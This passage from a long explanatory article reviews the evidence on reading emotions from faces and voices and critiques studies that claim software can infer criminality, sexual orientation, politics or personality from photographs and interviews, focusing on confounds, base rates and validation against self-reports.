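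The panel adapted its thresholds for hit rates from ones that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner published in 1999. Rates of 70% or more count as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Keltner is now one of the main defenders of the view that expressions carry information about emotion, so the panel did not invent the standard to discredit that view.

A meta-analysis covered 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, in which researchers provoked an emotion, usually in a laboratory, and recorded people's faces. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. For anger the figure was about 30%, according to the summary of the evidence in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021). In the other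 70% of episodes, angry people made a different face or showed no visible change. Laboratory anger is probably milder than everyday anger, but studies outside the laboratory gave similarly weak results.

People make the expected facial expressions much more reliably when asked to pose. Students from several countries did so for anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong consistency. They evidently know what an angry face is supposed to look like, even though people rarely make that face when they are angry.

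Whether people smile depends on whether they are interacting with others, as well as on their mood. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced the full smile that raises the cheeks, supposedly a sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with somebody at the time. Olympic medallists smiled while facing the crowd on the podium, but not while waiting behind the podium. In a study of family arguments, children raised their voices in 42% of angry situations but scowled in only 16%.

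Barrett and colleagues conclude that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from them. Very strong evidence shows that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, but the face could still be a useful sign. If only angry people scowled, every scowl would reveal anger, even if most angry people never scowled. The case against reading anger from scowls therefore depends on specificity (how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry), and most of the studies that recorded people's faces during emotions did not report it.

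### Actors and scenarios

Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, estimated specificity using 604 photographs of 155 professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor detailed scenarios to play, such as a biker who comes out of a bar to see a Porsche backing into his Harley. An actor who has to play that man convincingly has less reason to use a textbook angry face than a student told only to look angry.

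One group of 839 people read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. The researchers used these ratings to assign every scenario to an emotion. Trained coders recorded the facial movements in the photographs, and the researchers compared them with the expected face for that emotion, using the score

match = 2 × movements in common / total movements in both faces.

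The match score is twice the number of shared facial movements divided by the total number in both faces. If an actor makes four movements and the expected face has five, with three in common, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. For most emotions the typical score was below 0.4, which the researchers call weak. Fear, happiness and surprise reached 0.44 to 0.50. Awe scored higher, but only two scenarios evoked it.

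Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenarios, and about half of all their scowls came in scenarios that weren't angry. The second figure depends on how common anger was. Of the 604 scenarios, 128, or about 21%, were angry, so actors must have scowled in roughly 8% of the rest. Suppose office workers scowled at the same rates but were angry only 5% of the time. In 1,000 moments, they would scowl in 15 of the 50 angry ones and about 76 of the other 950. If software treated every scowl as anger, it would be right for about one scowl in six and would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

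The researchers then tested how much viewers rely on context. One group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another 845 rated each face with its scenario. The combined ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (typically 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The scenario outweighed the face for every emotion except anger. Ratings of the face alone and the scenario alone correlated at only 0.37, so people who saw just the face often missed what the actor was portraying. Barrett's favourite real example, which she uses again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a photograph of Serena Williams in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. In a close-up of her face alone, she seems to be in distress.

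This experiment has weaknesses. The actors were posing, and a still photograph loses the timing of an expression. Some scenarios named the emotion, which gave the text an unfair advantage over the face. Many also involved several emotions, so a defender of Ekman could argue that the faces should have shown a mixture too. That would help explain why the expected faces were even less specific in the most intense scenarios, which raters found more emotionally complex. But real quarrels at work also involve mixed emotions, so a product that works only when people feel one emotion at a time won't be much use there.

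### The case for informative expressions

Ekman hasn't changed his mind. He points to research on spontaneous expressions and on their links to activity in the brain and body. Jessica Tracy, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told Nature that critics make too much of a few counterexamples. In her view, one culture with a slightly different angry face doesn't refute the theory when most people in most cultures recognise the usual one.

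In *Mapping the Passions*, Tracy, Disa Sauter, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner replied that the review attacked a caricature, in which each of six emotions has exactly one facial expression. Sauter said she knew of no researcher in the field who believed that. "Happiness" covers amusement, pride, relief and other emotions that may look different from one another, so anyone who expects the same smile for all of them will find inconsistent results. They propose distinguishing more emotions rather than abandoning expressions as evidence.

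Cowen and Keltner have collected a lot of data for that map. With two colleagues, Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues asked listeners to judge about 2,000 brief vocal sounds, such as gasps, sighs and laughs, and distinguished 24 kinds of emotion in *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization*. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and a group at Google published a much larger study of faces in Nature. They used neural networks to look for 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports contests, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. A later summary by Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Cowen, on the website of Hume AI, describes more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend into each other without sharp boundaries. (Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells software for analysing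 voices. Barrett, for her part, has a rival theory to defend.)

The video study is good evidence against the idea that faces move more or less at random. It doesn't show that anyone can read a feeling from a face, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and a wedding guest may smile even when bored. Barrett could accept the whole result, since she also expects people to fit their facial expressions to the situation. The vocal study shows that listeners hear 24 kinds of emotion, but it doesn't show that the people making the sounds felt those emotions.

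The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that faces carry information, that people smile more when happy than chance would predict, and that no emotion always produces the same expression. They disagree about how much regularity is enough. If viewers choose the same word from a list of six 20% or 30% of the time, some researchers see a shared human signal and others see very little. A scientist studying evolution may care about a weak signal that exists everywhere, but an employer needs one strong enough to read a particular employee at a particular moment.

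Researchers on both sides also doubt the software. Ekman wrote to several of the largest software companies asking for evidence that their automated methods worked, and by 2020 none had answered. In the article reprinted by Scientific American, he said he knew of no evidence for their claims.

### Software that agrees with onlookers

The dispute matters to software makers because most training labels come from observers, and a model will learn the observers' mistakes. Researchers have recently started checking models more often against people's own reports of their feelings.

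The clearest test so far used voices. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had labelled for excitement (from calm to excited) and pleasantness (from negative to positive). They then tested the models on two other collections. One contains 273 natural monologues, whose speakers rated their own feelings straight after talking. The other contains acted conversations, including 2,411 segments for which the actors rated themselves after watching the recording. The table gives the results for the model that used only the voice. The score is a version of correlation that also penalises ratings that are too high or too low overall, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

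| Recordings | Quality scored | Agreement with listeners | Agreement with speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural monologues | Excitement | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Natural monologues | Pleasantness | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Acted conversations | Excitement | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations | Pleasantness | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On natural speech, the model's scores for excitement matched listeners' ratings moderately well but had almost no relation to how excited the speakers said they felt. The comparison isn't exact, because listeners rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the model's scores over each monologue didn't bring them closer to the speakers' own ratings of excitement. The results for acted recordings look much better, perhaps because the actors watched themselves before rating their emotions and so judged them as an onlooker would.

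The human listeners did no better than this model on excitement, and only somewhat better on pleasantness. Agreement between their average rating of each monologue and the speaker's own rating was −0.18 for excitement and 0.35 for pleasantness. A model trained to reproduce such listeners' ratings can't be expected to detect what the listeners missed, and another million labels of the same kind wouldn't help much.

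El-Tawil and colleagues found that software did well when speakers' words were personally significant. A language model rated that significance from 1 to 5. For the most significant passages, the language model's estimates of pleasantness agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 in the monologues and 0.7 in the acted conversations. For the least significant monologues, agreement was close to zero. The result is promising, but the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. The result is also about words, and someone who describes a painful divorce has more or less told the software how she feels. Customers discussing a late parcel may reveal less about their feelings.

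Tests of faces are more mixed, and one is rather favourable. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) compared the output of FaceReader, a commercial program, with people's own reports in two groups. The correlations for pleasantness were 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in the other. In the second group, the correlations were 0.87 for happiness, 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. These are far higher than the review's averages would suggest, and they are evidence against the claim that such software detects nothing. But the plausible range for anger ran from 0.29 to 0.82, which points to a small sample. FaceReader's scores for arousal, meaning how worked up people were, did not correlate significantly with their reports in either group. Because the correlation for pleasantness differed so much between the groups,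 a buyer can't assume the better figure.

*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with another commercial program, iMotions. The researchers filmed 148 Korean adults watching clips meant to produce joy, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion, then asked them how they had felt. Their facial expressions did not always match what they reported feeling.

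Newer general-purpose models also seem to match onlookers' impressions better than people's own reports of what they feel. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, on people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.86 to those of human onlookers. In a second study, the similarity to what participants reported feeling was 0.69. Participants gave these reports only after the robot had finished handing them things, so faulty memory may account for some of the difference. The rest of the problem is that a frown of concentration looks much like a frown of annoyance, and the model can't distinguish them by sight.

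A model that used eye movements instead of faces was also worse at predicting what people felt than what emotion they saw in someone else. *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025) tracked the eyes of people watching an actor and combined this data with the viewers' personality scores and the emotion the actor was meant to show. The best model scored 0.77, on a scale up to 1, at predicting how pleasant the viewers thought the actor's emotion was, but 0.58 at predicting how pleasant they themselves felt.

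Some researchers distinguish between how people perceive emotion and what a person feels. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) checked automatic labels against 22 people's judgments of 126 images, and presents the close match as evidence about how people perceive emotion. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) also used automated face analysis, but states that it does not infer feelings directly from faces. A vendor could cite results like these, unaltered, to advertise a product that "detects emotions".

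Older accuracy figures are no guide to current software. In a 2017 contest, programs for recognising facial movements fell from over 90% accuracy on ideal laboratory images to below 83% on everyday ones. By 2020 Affectiva, an emotion software company, was claiming accuracy "in the 90th percentile". Today's programs probably track faces better, but even if they recorded every movement perfectly, the vendor would still have to infer what the person was feeling.

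### Applying the experiments to a product

FaceReader and iMotions were the only products on sale that these experiments tested, and none of the experiments tested a product in a call centre or a job interview. They can't show, for example, that MorphCast fails in meetings. But they do rule out two common sales arguments: that science has already established the link between faces and feelings, and that agreement with onlookers proves software can detect what people feel.

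A crowd's average emotion is easier to estimate than one person's emotion. Martinez, the computer vision researcher on the 2019 panel, grants that software might reveal something about a group's average reaction. Suppose a score correlates at only 0.3 with enjoyment, and guests at one event enjoy themselves half a standard deviation more than guests at another. Their average scores should differ by 0.15 standard deviations. With 1,000 guests at each event, random error in that difference is only about 0.045, so the software would very probably rank the events correctly. This works only if the errors are random. If one event has puppies outdoors and the other has an open bar in a dark room, squinting and shadows will shift a whole crowd's scores, and averaging over more guests won't remove that error.

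For individuals, a buyer should ask for people's own reports, collected at the time, as the independent measure. Self-reports are also imperfect, because some people struggle to put feelings into words and few employees will say in a manager's survey that the manager makes them angry. But when the software and an employee disagree, the vendor would need a third measure of the feeling, independent of both, to show that the software is right. Barrett and colleagues found that no such measure exists.

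## Studies that predict character from photographs

Researchers who predict personality, political allegiance or criminal record from faces need photographs and labels, and the internet has plenty of both. They don't need to know what people felt when they were photographed, because these characteristics last for years, while a feeling passes in minutes.

In most of these studies, researchers collect photographs of two groups, such as people with and without a criminal record, then train a classifier on most of the photographs and test it on the rest. Many use cross-validation, which means dividing the photographs into, say, ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part has been used for testing. Testing on held-out photographs can reveal that a model has only memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a *confound*, which is something other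 than the trait being studied that lets the model predict the label. For example, if every photograph of a person with a criminal record came from the same police camera, a model could classify the held-out photographs correctly by detecting traces of that camera.

### Criminal records

Wu and Zhang (2016) collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or visible scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals, although 330 of these were wanted suspects whose pictures the police had published. A city police department supplied the other 400 photographs. For the 1,126 "non-criminals", a program gathered portraits of waiters, drivers, lawyers and professors from the web. The best classifier, a neural network, sorted 89.5% of the men correctly; labelling every man a non-criminal would have scored 61%. Wu and Zhang wrote that their results "establish the validity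 of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

In their reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang explained that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government ID portraits, while organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. A man posing for his firm's website has a reason to look friendly, and the measurements are consistent with this. Going by the averages in their original paper, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 23% smaller in the criminals, and their upper lips were 20% more curved. Smiling widens the mouth and straightens the upper lip, so critics suggested that the network had learned to detect faint smiles.

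Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look. They nearly conceded the point, because a network can use a relaxed mouth as easily as a smile, and they had controlled only for obvious expressions. They also answered the complaint that some of the innocent men wore white collars, saying they had cropped out the clothing. But they had no information about the men's social status, and they expected accuracy to drop if anyone controlled for it.

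They had also run their own checks. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which shows that the network hadn't simply memorised faces. But shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so this check can't show whether the network was detecting criminal faces or police photographs. In another check they added visual noise to hide any trace of particular cameras, and the network still scored 77%, but the noise wouldn't have hidden a relaxed mouth.

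In the reply, Wu and Zhang also described their purpose differently, saying they had only wanted to know whether a machine could form first impressions as people do. But their labels came from the police, and a test of first impressions needs labels from onlookers. Wu and Zhang admitted that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight". They opposed any practical use and gave a calculation that supports their position. If 0.36% of people commit crimes, and the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, a man it flags has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

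Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, found a starker version of the same flaw in a study by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy. All the "criminals" came from an American archive of mugshots, and all the "non-criminals" from five other collections. The mugshots were black-and-white prints, rephotographed with one model of camera. The other pictures were colour photographs of live people, which the researchers converted to black and white. The two sets also used different file formats. Any of these differences would have been enough to tell the sets apart. Hashemi and Hall mentioned the different sources but thought the effect slight. The journal has since retracted the paper, though for a failure to seek ethics approval, according to McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*.

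To show how easy the task is, Bowyer and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier on 1,721 mugshots from that archive and 1,721 faces from a standard research collection. It labelled 95.86% of the held-out pictures correctly. They also ran it on 689 faces from a third collection, which included few if any convicted people, and it labelled 63% of them as criminals. Neither of the criminality studies had included a test on a separate collection. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study in which all the pictures for each label come from a different source.

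Experiments on human judges have also used photographs from different sources for the groups being compared. In a Cornell University study, people could sometimes tell criminals from innocent people by their faces, but the criminals appeared in mugshots and the innocent people were students photographed on campus. A later Cornell study took all its pictures from one source, and accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

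Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no such classifier could work, because the label makes no sense. Five photographs of one man might show him before he ever thinks of committing a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Anyone who labels all five "criminal" has to believe that people are born criminals, while anyone who changes the label partway through has to believe that planning, offending or being convicted alters the face. The law also varies, so a marijuana smoker may be a criminal in one American state and not in another. This is a good argument against reading criminal character from faces, but it doesn't rule out a weak correlation between faces and convictions, because police and juries might treat people with certain faces more harshly.

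### Sexual orientation

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could tell gay people from straight people in photographs from dating sites. They used about 35,000 pictures of white Americans and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partner they were looking for. The software's scores, which made headlines, were 81% for men and 71% for women from one photograph of each person, and 91% and 83% from five. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

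These percentages are not the share of people whom the software classified correctly, although even Andrews and colleagues, who criticise the study, call them "accuracy scores". They are values of the "area under the curve", or AUC. Pick one gay man and one straight man at random and let the software score both. An AUC of 0.81 means that it gives the gay man the higher score in 81% of such pairs. Classifying one man on his own is harder, because there is nobody to compare him with. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the groups are the same size, the best possible share of correct classifications is

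Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ converts a distance from the mean, in standard deviations, into the share of people below it. For an AUC of 0.81 this comes to 73%.

The share falls much further at a realistic base rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay. With the same cut-off, the software would flag about 37 of them, along with 254 straight men, so about one flagged man in eight would be gay. Using five photographs per man would raise this to about one in five. Leuner (2018) reports in *A Replication Study* that Andrew Gelman and colleagues made this objection and suggested a third answer, "unsure", for doubtful cases.

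Wang and Kosinski also offered a biological explanation, the prenatal hormone theory. It holds that unusual hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face, so that gay men tend to have more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones. To measure femininity, they trained a second network to tell men from women and used its estimated probability that a face was female. Such a network could just as well respond to plucked eyebrows or make-up. Their better evidence was that the outline of the face alone, which people can't easily change, predicted men's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.75.

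Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied that taking a selfie from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. They also surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women more often wore make-up, that gay men and lesbians more often wore glasses, and that straight men were more likely to have beards and to work outdoors. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 the network achieved from a photograph.

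Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 dating-site photographs from many countries and got the same basic result, with an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women from one photograph. But Leuner's software did better on women, whereas Wang and Kosinski's had done better on men. The outline of the face was also among the worst predictors in Leuner's study, after being among the best in the first. This fits poorly with a theory about hormones and bone, although Leuner's subjects were also younger and more ethnically varied.

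Leuner then looked for confounds, with mixed results:

- **Lighting and colour.** Leuner shrank each picture to a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which nobody could make out a nose or a jaw. A model trained on these grids scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as a model that used only the shape of the face. Make-up, lighting and photo editing could all produce such differences.
- **Pose.** The angle of the head had little relation to orientation. The strongest correlation was 0.16, for men tilting their heads. But Leuner had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles, which makes this a weak test of the selfie explanation.
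- **Beards and glasses.** Among men, evening out either feature between the two groups barely changed the result, so neither can explain it alone. Too few straight women wore glasses for the same test, and Leuner didn't test make-up.
- **Changes of appearance.** Agüera y Arcas and his two co-authors had photographed themselves twice, in styles that looked stereotypically gay and stereotypically straight. Leuner's three models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner puts the odds of this at 1 in 512, but that treats every label as a coin toss. A model that called everybody straight would also have passed.

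A larger problem is that the pictures of gay and straight people mostly came from different sites. All the pictures of straight people came from one general dating site, while at least 90% of the pictures that Leuner downloaded of gay people came from two sites that cater only to gay men or only to lesbians. Leuner notes that sites may compress photographs differently. The replication therefore has a milder form of the flaw that Bowyer and colleagues found in the criminality studies. It confirms that dating photographs contain information about orientation, but does not show how much of that information is in the face.

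### Politics and trustworthiness

In 2021 Kosinski published a study that predicted political orientation from the profile pictures of more than a million people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Shown one liberal and one conservative, his software told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Some of that accuracy came from demographics, because older white men, for instance, are more often conservative. When both people in a pair were of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy was 69%, though the pictures were still ones people had chosen themselves.

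Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang removed that choice in a study published in 2024. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, hair tied back, no jewellery or make-up, and a black T-shirt over their clothes. The software's predictions still correlated at 0.22 with the participants' answers about their politics after the researchers controlled for age, sex and ethnicity. Human judges did about as well, at 0.21. By the formula for trait scores given earlier, a correlation of 0.22 means that when the software places someone on the conservative side of the median, it is right 57% of the time. The correlation is weak, but it is the best evidence so far that a carefully controlled photograph of a face carries some information about a person's opinions.

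In 2020, Lou Safra and colleagues reported that faces in European portraits had come to look more trustworthy between 1500 and 2000, and took this as a sign that people had come to trust one another more. Their software had learned from people's ratings of computer-generated faces, so its scores estimated how trustworthy a face looked. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that looking trustworthy, being trustworthy and trusting others are three different things. Sitters might have looked more trustworthy simply because they followed a fashion for pleasant portraits.

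The scores also captured appearances poorly. On photographs of real people, they correlated at only 0.22 with human ratings of trustworthiness, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. All the training faces were white, most of the raters were modern Westerners, and the portraits mainly showed rich men. The claimed link with democracy was not statistically significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared once the analysis controlled for date. Safra and colleagues later noted in their online materials that the software rates only perceived trustworthiness. This is accurate, but it removes the support for their conclusion about social trust.

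### Personality and the careers of MBA graduates

The strongest current case for reading character from photographs comes from economics. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) scored the Big Five personality traits from the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 people who graduated from leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023, then compared the scores with the graduates' careers. The career outcomes don't come from the photographs, the sample is very large, and the researchers controlled for far more than earlier studies did.

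The software came from Kachur and colleagues, who had asked volunteers to submit photographs and fill in a Big Five questionnaire. The first version used 31,367 images, according to Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs*. A later version used data from 128,453 people. In the original tests, correlations between the software's scores and people's own answers ran from 0.14 to 0.36. A person whom the software scores above the median on a trait therefore has a 54% to 62% chance of being above the median by their own answers. Guenzel and colleagues call these correlations comparable to those between people's own answers and their co-workers' ratings. That is generous, since the correlations with co-workers' ratings run from 0.30 to 0.41.

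For each outcome, they estimated a weight for each of the five scores, combined the weighted scores, and compared the most "desirable" fifth of graduates with the least "desirable" fifth. The table shows the gaps between the two groups.

| Outcome | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank of business school, with controls | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
| First salary, comparing people who graduated in the same year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
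| First salary, with controls including race, attractiveness and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| The same, also comparing people in the same occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Time spent at first employer | 20% | 37% |

With the controls, the salary gap for men is larger than the 3.5% gap between Black and white men in the same data. For women, it is smaller than the corresponding 7.3% gap. Some patterns match research with questionnaires. For example, graduates with more conscientious-looking photographs attended better schools. The scores had little relation to grades or entrance tests, so an employer might learn something from them that isn't in a transcript.

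For judging one applicant, though, the link is tiny. In a bell-shaped distribution the top and bottom fifths average 1.4 standard deviations above and below the mean, so

salary gap ≈ 2.8 × *r* × *s*,

where *r* is the correlation between score and salary, and *s* is the spread of salaries on a logarithmic scale, about 0.5 here. Even the larger gaps, 8.4% and 11.8%, imply correlations of only about 0.06 for men and 0.08 for women. A graduate with an above-median score has a 52% or 53% chance of an above-median salary. Guenzel and colleagues say themselves that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

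They also chose the weights using the same people on whom they measured the gap. Even five random numbers would produce some gap this way, because the weights are chosen to fit that sample. The gap due to chance is roughly 2.8 × *s* × √(5/*n*) for *n* people. In the main sample that is only one or two percentage points. It matters much more in a follow-up at several elite schools, where the researchers matched 1,100 people to LinkedIn profiles and reported salary gaps of 22% for men and about 16% for women. If salaries vary as much there, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points, and more once they analysed men and women separately.

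The salaries are also estimates, which Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the data, calculates from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study can therefore show which kinds of jobs people got, but not which of two colleagues in the same job earned more.

Many of the pictures also seem to be more recent than the jobs they are supposed to predict. For 273 people the researchers had both a business-school photograph and a LinkedIn photograph, and the LinkedIn one was eight years newer on average. By then, career success can affect how a graduate looks in a photograph, for example by paying for a better haircut or a professional photographer. The follow-up used some of the older photographs, which avoid this problem, but mixed them with LinkedIn ones.

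Guenzel and colleagues used the same 273 people to check whether the scores were stable. A one-point difference on the older photograph went with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points on the newer one, depending on the trait. That is fairly good over eight years, although a face keeps much of its shape whether or not that shape is related to character. They also report that the figure rises to between 0.93 and 0.96 if they force the fitted line through zero. The higher figure is not evidence of stability, because the scores cluster around 0.5 and two unrelated sets of such scores would also give about 0.95.

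The five scores aren't very distinct from one another either. Among men, the score for extraversion correlates at 0.70 with conscientiousness and 0.74 with openness. Among women, extraversion and conscientiousness are almost unrelated, at 0.03. Kachur and colleagues trained separate networks for men and women, and this gap is more likely to come from the networks relying on different cues than from such a large difference in personality between male and female MBA graduates.

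The researchers warn against using the method to hire. They call it statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change. Even if a firm adjusted the software to give equal results for each race and sex, it would still reject some people in each group because of their faces. Somebody who worked to become more conscientious would get no credit if her face stayed the same. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* was harsher and grouped the paper with the studies of criminality and sexuality. The comparison is fairer as a warning about what a vendor might do with the result, but it is unfair to the research design, since these photographs all came from the same kind of source and the researchers controlled for smiling, glasses, blur and signs of editing.

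The 2026 version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* adds that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits the software assigns to them, and earn more when those traits suit the job. One would expect this if the software measures personality, but also if employers hire salespeople who look outgoing.

### Three explanations for a correct guess

Even when researchers have removed differences between cameras and websites, a model that beats chance could do so for three reasons.

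The first possibility is a real link between face and trait. Guenzel and colleagues point out that genes influence the shape of the face and account for 30% to 60% of the differences between people in the Big Five personality traits, and that hormones also affect both face and behaviour. Some of the same genes or hormones may affect both, but these findings don't show that they do. Genes also influence both height and eye colour, but nobody can work out a person's height from their eye colour.

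Second, people choose how they present themselves in photographs, including their glasses, make-up, expression and camera angle, and which picture they upload. A conscientious person may take more trouble over a LinkedIn photograph, so the picture would carry information about her, but she could quickly remove that information by changing the photograph. In the McGill article, a face-reading app compared the writer to a bear. When he took another picture in the same clothes and light, this time smiling, the app compared him to a horse.

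The third is how other people treat someone because of their face. This treatment can change the person, as when a good-looking child is welcomed more warmly and grows up more sociable. *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found a slight but consistent link of this kind. The treatment can also change only the outcome that the software is trained to predict. If employers pay more to people who look competent, software can predict salaries from faces without detecting competence at all. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but that doesn't rule this out, because a face can look competent without being attractive. An employer who chose job candidates with such software would repeat other employers' prejudices.

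Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game* notes that smoking, asthma and years of work in the sun make people look older. Money and medical care help others look young. Even a laboratory photograph can contain these signs of a person's circumstances, and a model's output can treat them as evidence of character.

A study could tell the three explanations apart by photographing the same people in different ways and at different ages. It would need a picture that each person chose and one taken under fixed conditions, as in Kosinski's laboratory. It would have to start in early childhood, before other people's reactions had had much time to shape anyone. The trait would have to be measured without anybody seeing the face, for example through written work marked anonymously. The explanations then predict different results:

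| Explanation | Pictures people chose | Standardised pictures of adults | Standardised pictures of young children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real link | Predict the trait | Predict the trait | Predict the child's trait at that age |
| Self-presentation | Predict the trait | Mostly fail | Fail |
| Treatment that changes the person | Predict the trait | Predict the trait | Predict little at first, more as the child grows up |
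| Treatment that changes only the label | Predict salary or convictions, but not the trait | The same | Predict later salary or convictions, but not the trait |

Strangers should also rate how each child looks. If how people treat a child is the cause, these ratings should account for much of the link between face and adult trait.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest two other tests of the claim that criminals can be recognized by their faces. One would use identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. Identical twins share their genes, so software that picked out the convicted twin would have found something other than an inborn criminal face. The other test would use pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph, such as a picture of a sports team, so that camera and lighting match. An outside body should keep the test pictures and limit the number of attempts,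 because researchers with unlimited attempts will eventually find a model that does well by chance.

None of the studies that used software to predict traits from faces followed people from childhood or compared twins. Kosinski's laboratory study did the most to rule out other explanations, and the way people presented themselves in the photographs is unlikely to explain its whole result. But its participants were adults who had lived with their faces for years, so the study can't separate a real link between faces and traits from the effects of how others treated people because of their faces.

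## Validation studies of personality scores from interviews and text

An interview gives software more information than a photograph does. Applicants talk for several minutes about things they have done, and someone who ran a long project well will probably mention it. Industrial psychologists, who study hiring, have tested automated interview scores with most of the checks they would use on a questionnaire. Their results are the best evidence that such software can measure something about a person.

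### A thousand mock interviews

For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built their own software and tested it on 1,073 mock video interviews. The interviewees were 324 paid online workers and two groups of students, one of 432 and one of 317. Each group answered different questions. For example, some of the online workers described a dream job, while the group of 317 students answered questions written to bring out each Big Five trait, such as one about how they had managed a long project.

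The software recorded what people said (word counts, types of word, common phrases), how they sounded (pitch, loudness, speed) and how their faces and heads moved. The researchers used the facial movements themselves and avoided programs that label a face "angry" or "sad", citing the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues.

Most participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Separately, at least three trained raters watched each video and rated the speaker's personality. For every trait in every group, the researchers trained one model to predict the questionnaire answers and another to predict the raters' impressions, for a total of 30 models.

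Models trained to predict raters' impressions did much better than models trained to predict questionnaire scores. On new people from the same group, the first kind correlated with the raters' impressions at 0.40 on average, and the second kind correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.12. When the researchers tested each model on the other groups, who had answered different questions, the averages were 0.37 and 0.07. At a correlation of 0.07, a person whom the software places above the median on a trait has a 52% chance of being above it according to her own questionnaire answers.

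Some of the questionnaire models were nevertheless very consistent over time. Another 99 students did the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average, and one model's agreeableness scores for the two interviews correlated at 0.85. But its scores correlated at only 0.06 and 0.21 with the scores from the agreeableness models built on the other two groups, so it was measuring something stable that probably wasn't agreeableness. More data might help, since these models were each trained on only 170 to 382 people, and the model built on 3 million interview transcripts did much better.

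Results for the models trained on raters' impressions varied a lot by trait. The table's third column shows the usual retest, and the fourth shows a harder retest, in which a model built on one group scores the first interview and a model built on another scores the second.

| Trait | Agreement with raters, same group | Same model, second interview | Different model, second interview | Raters' agreement with people's own answers |
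| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

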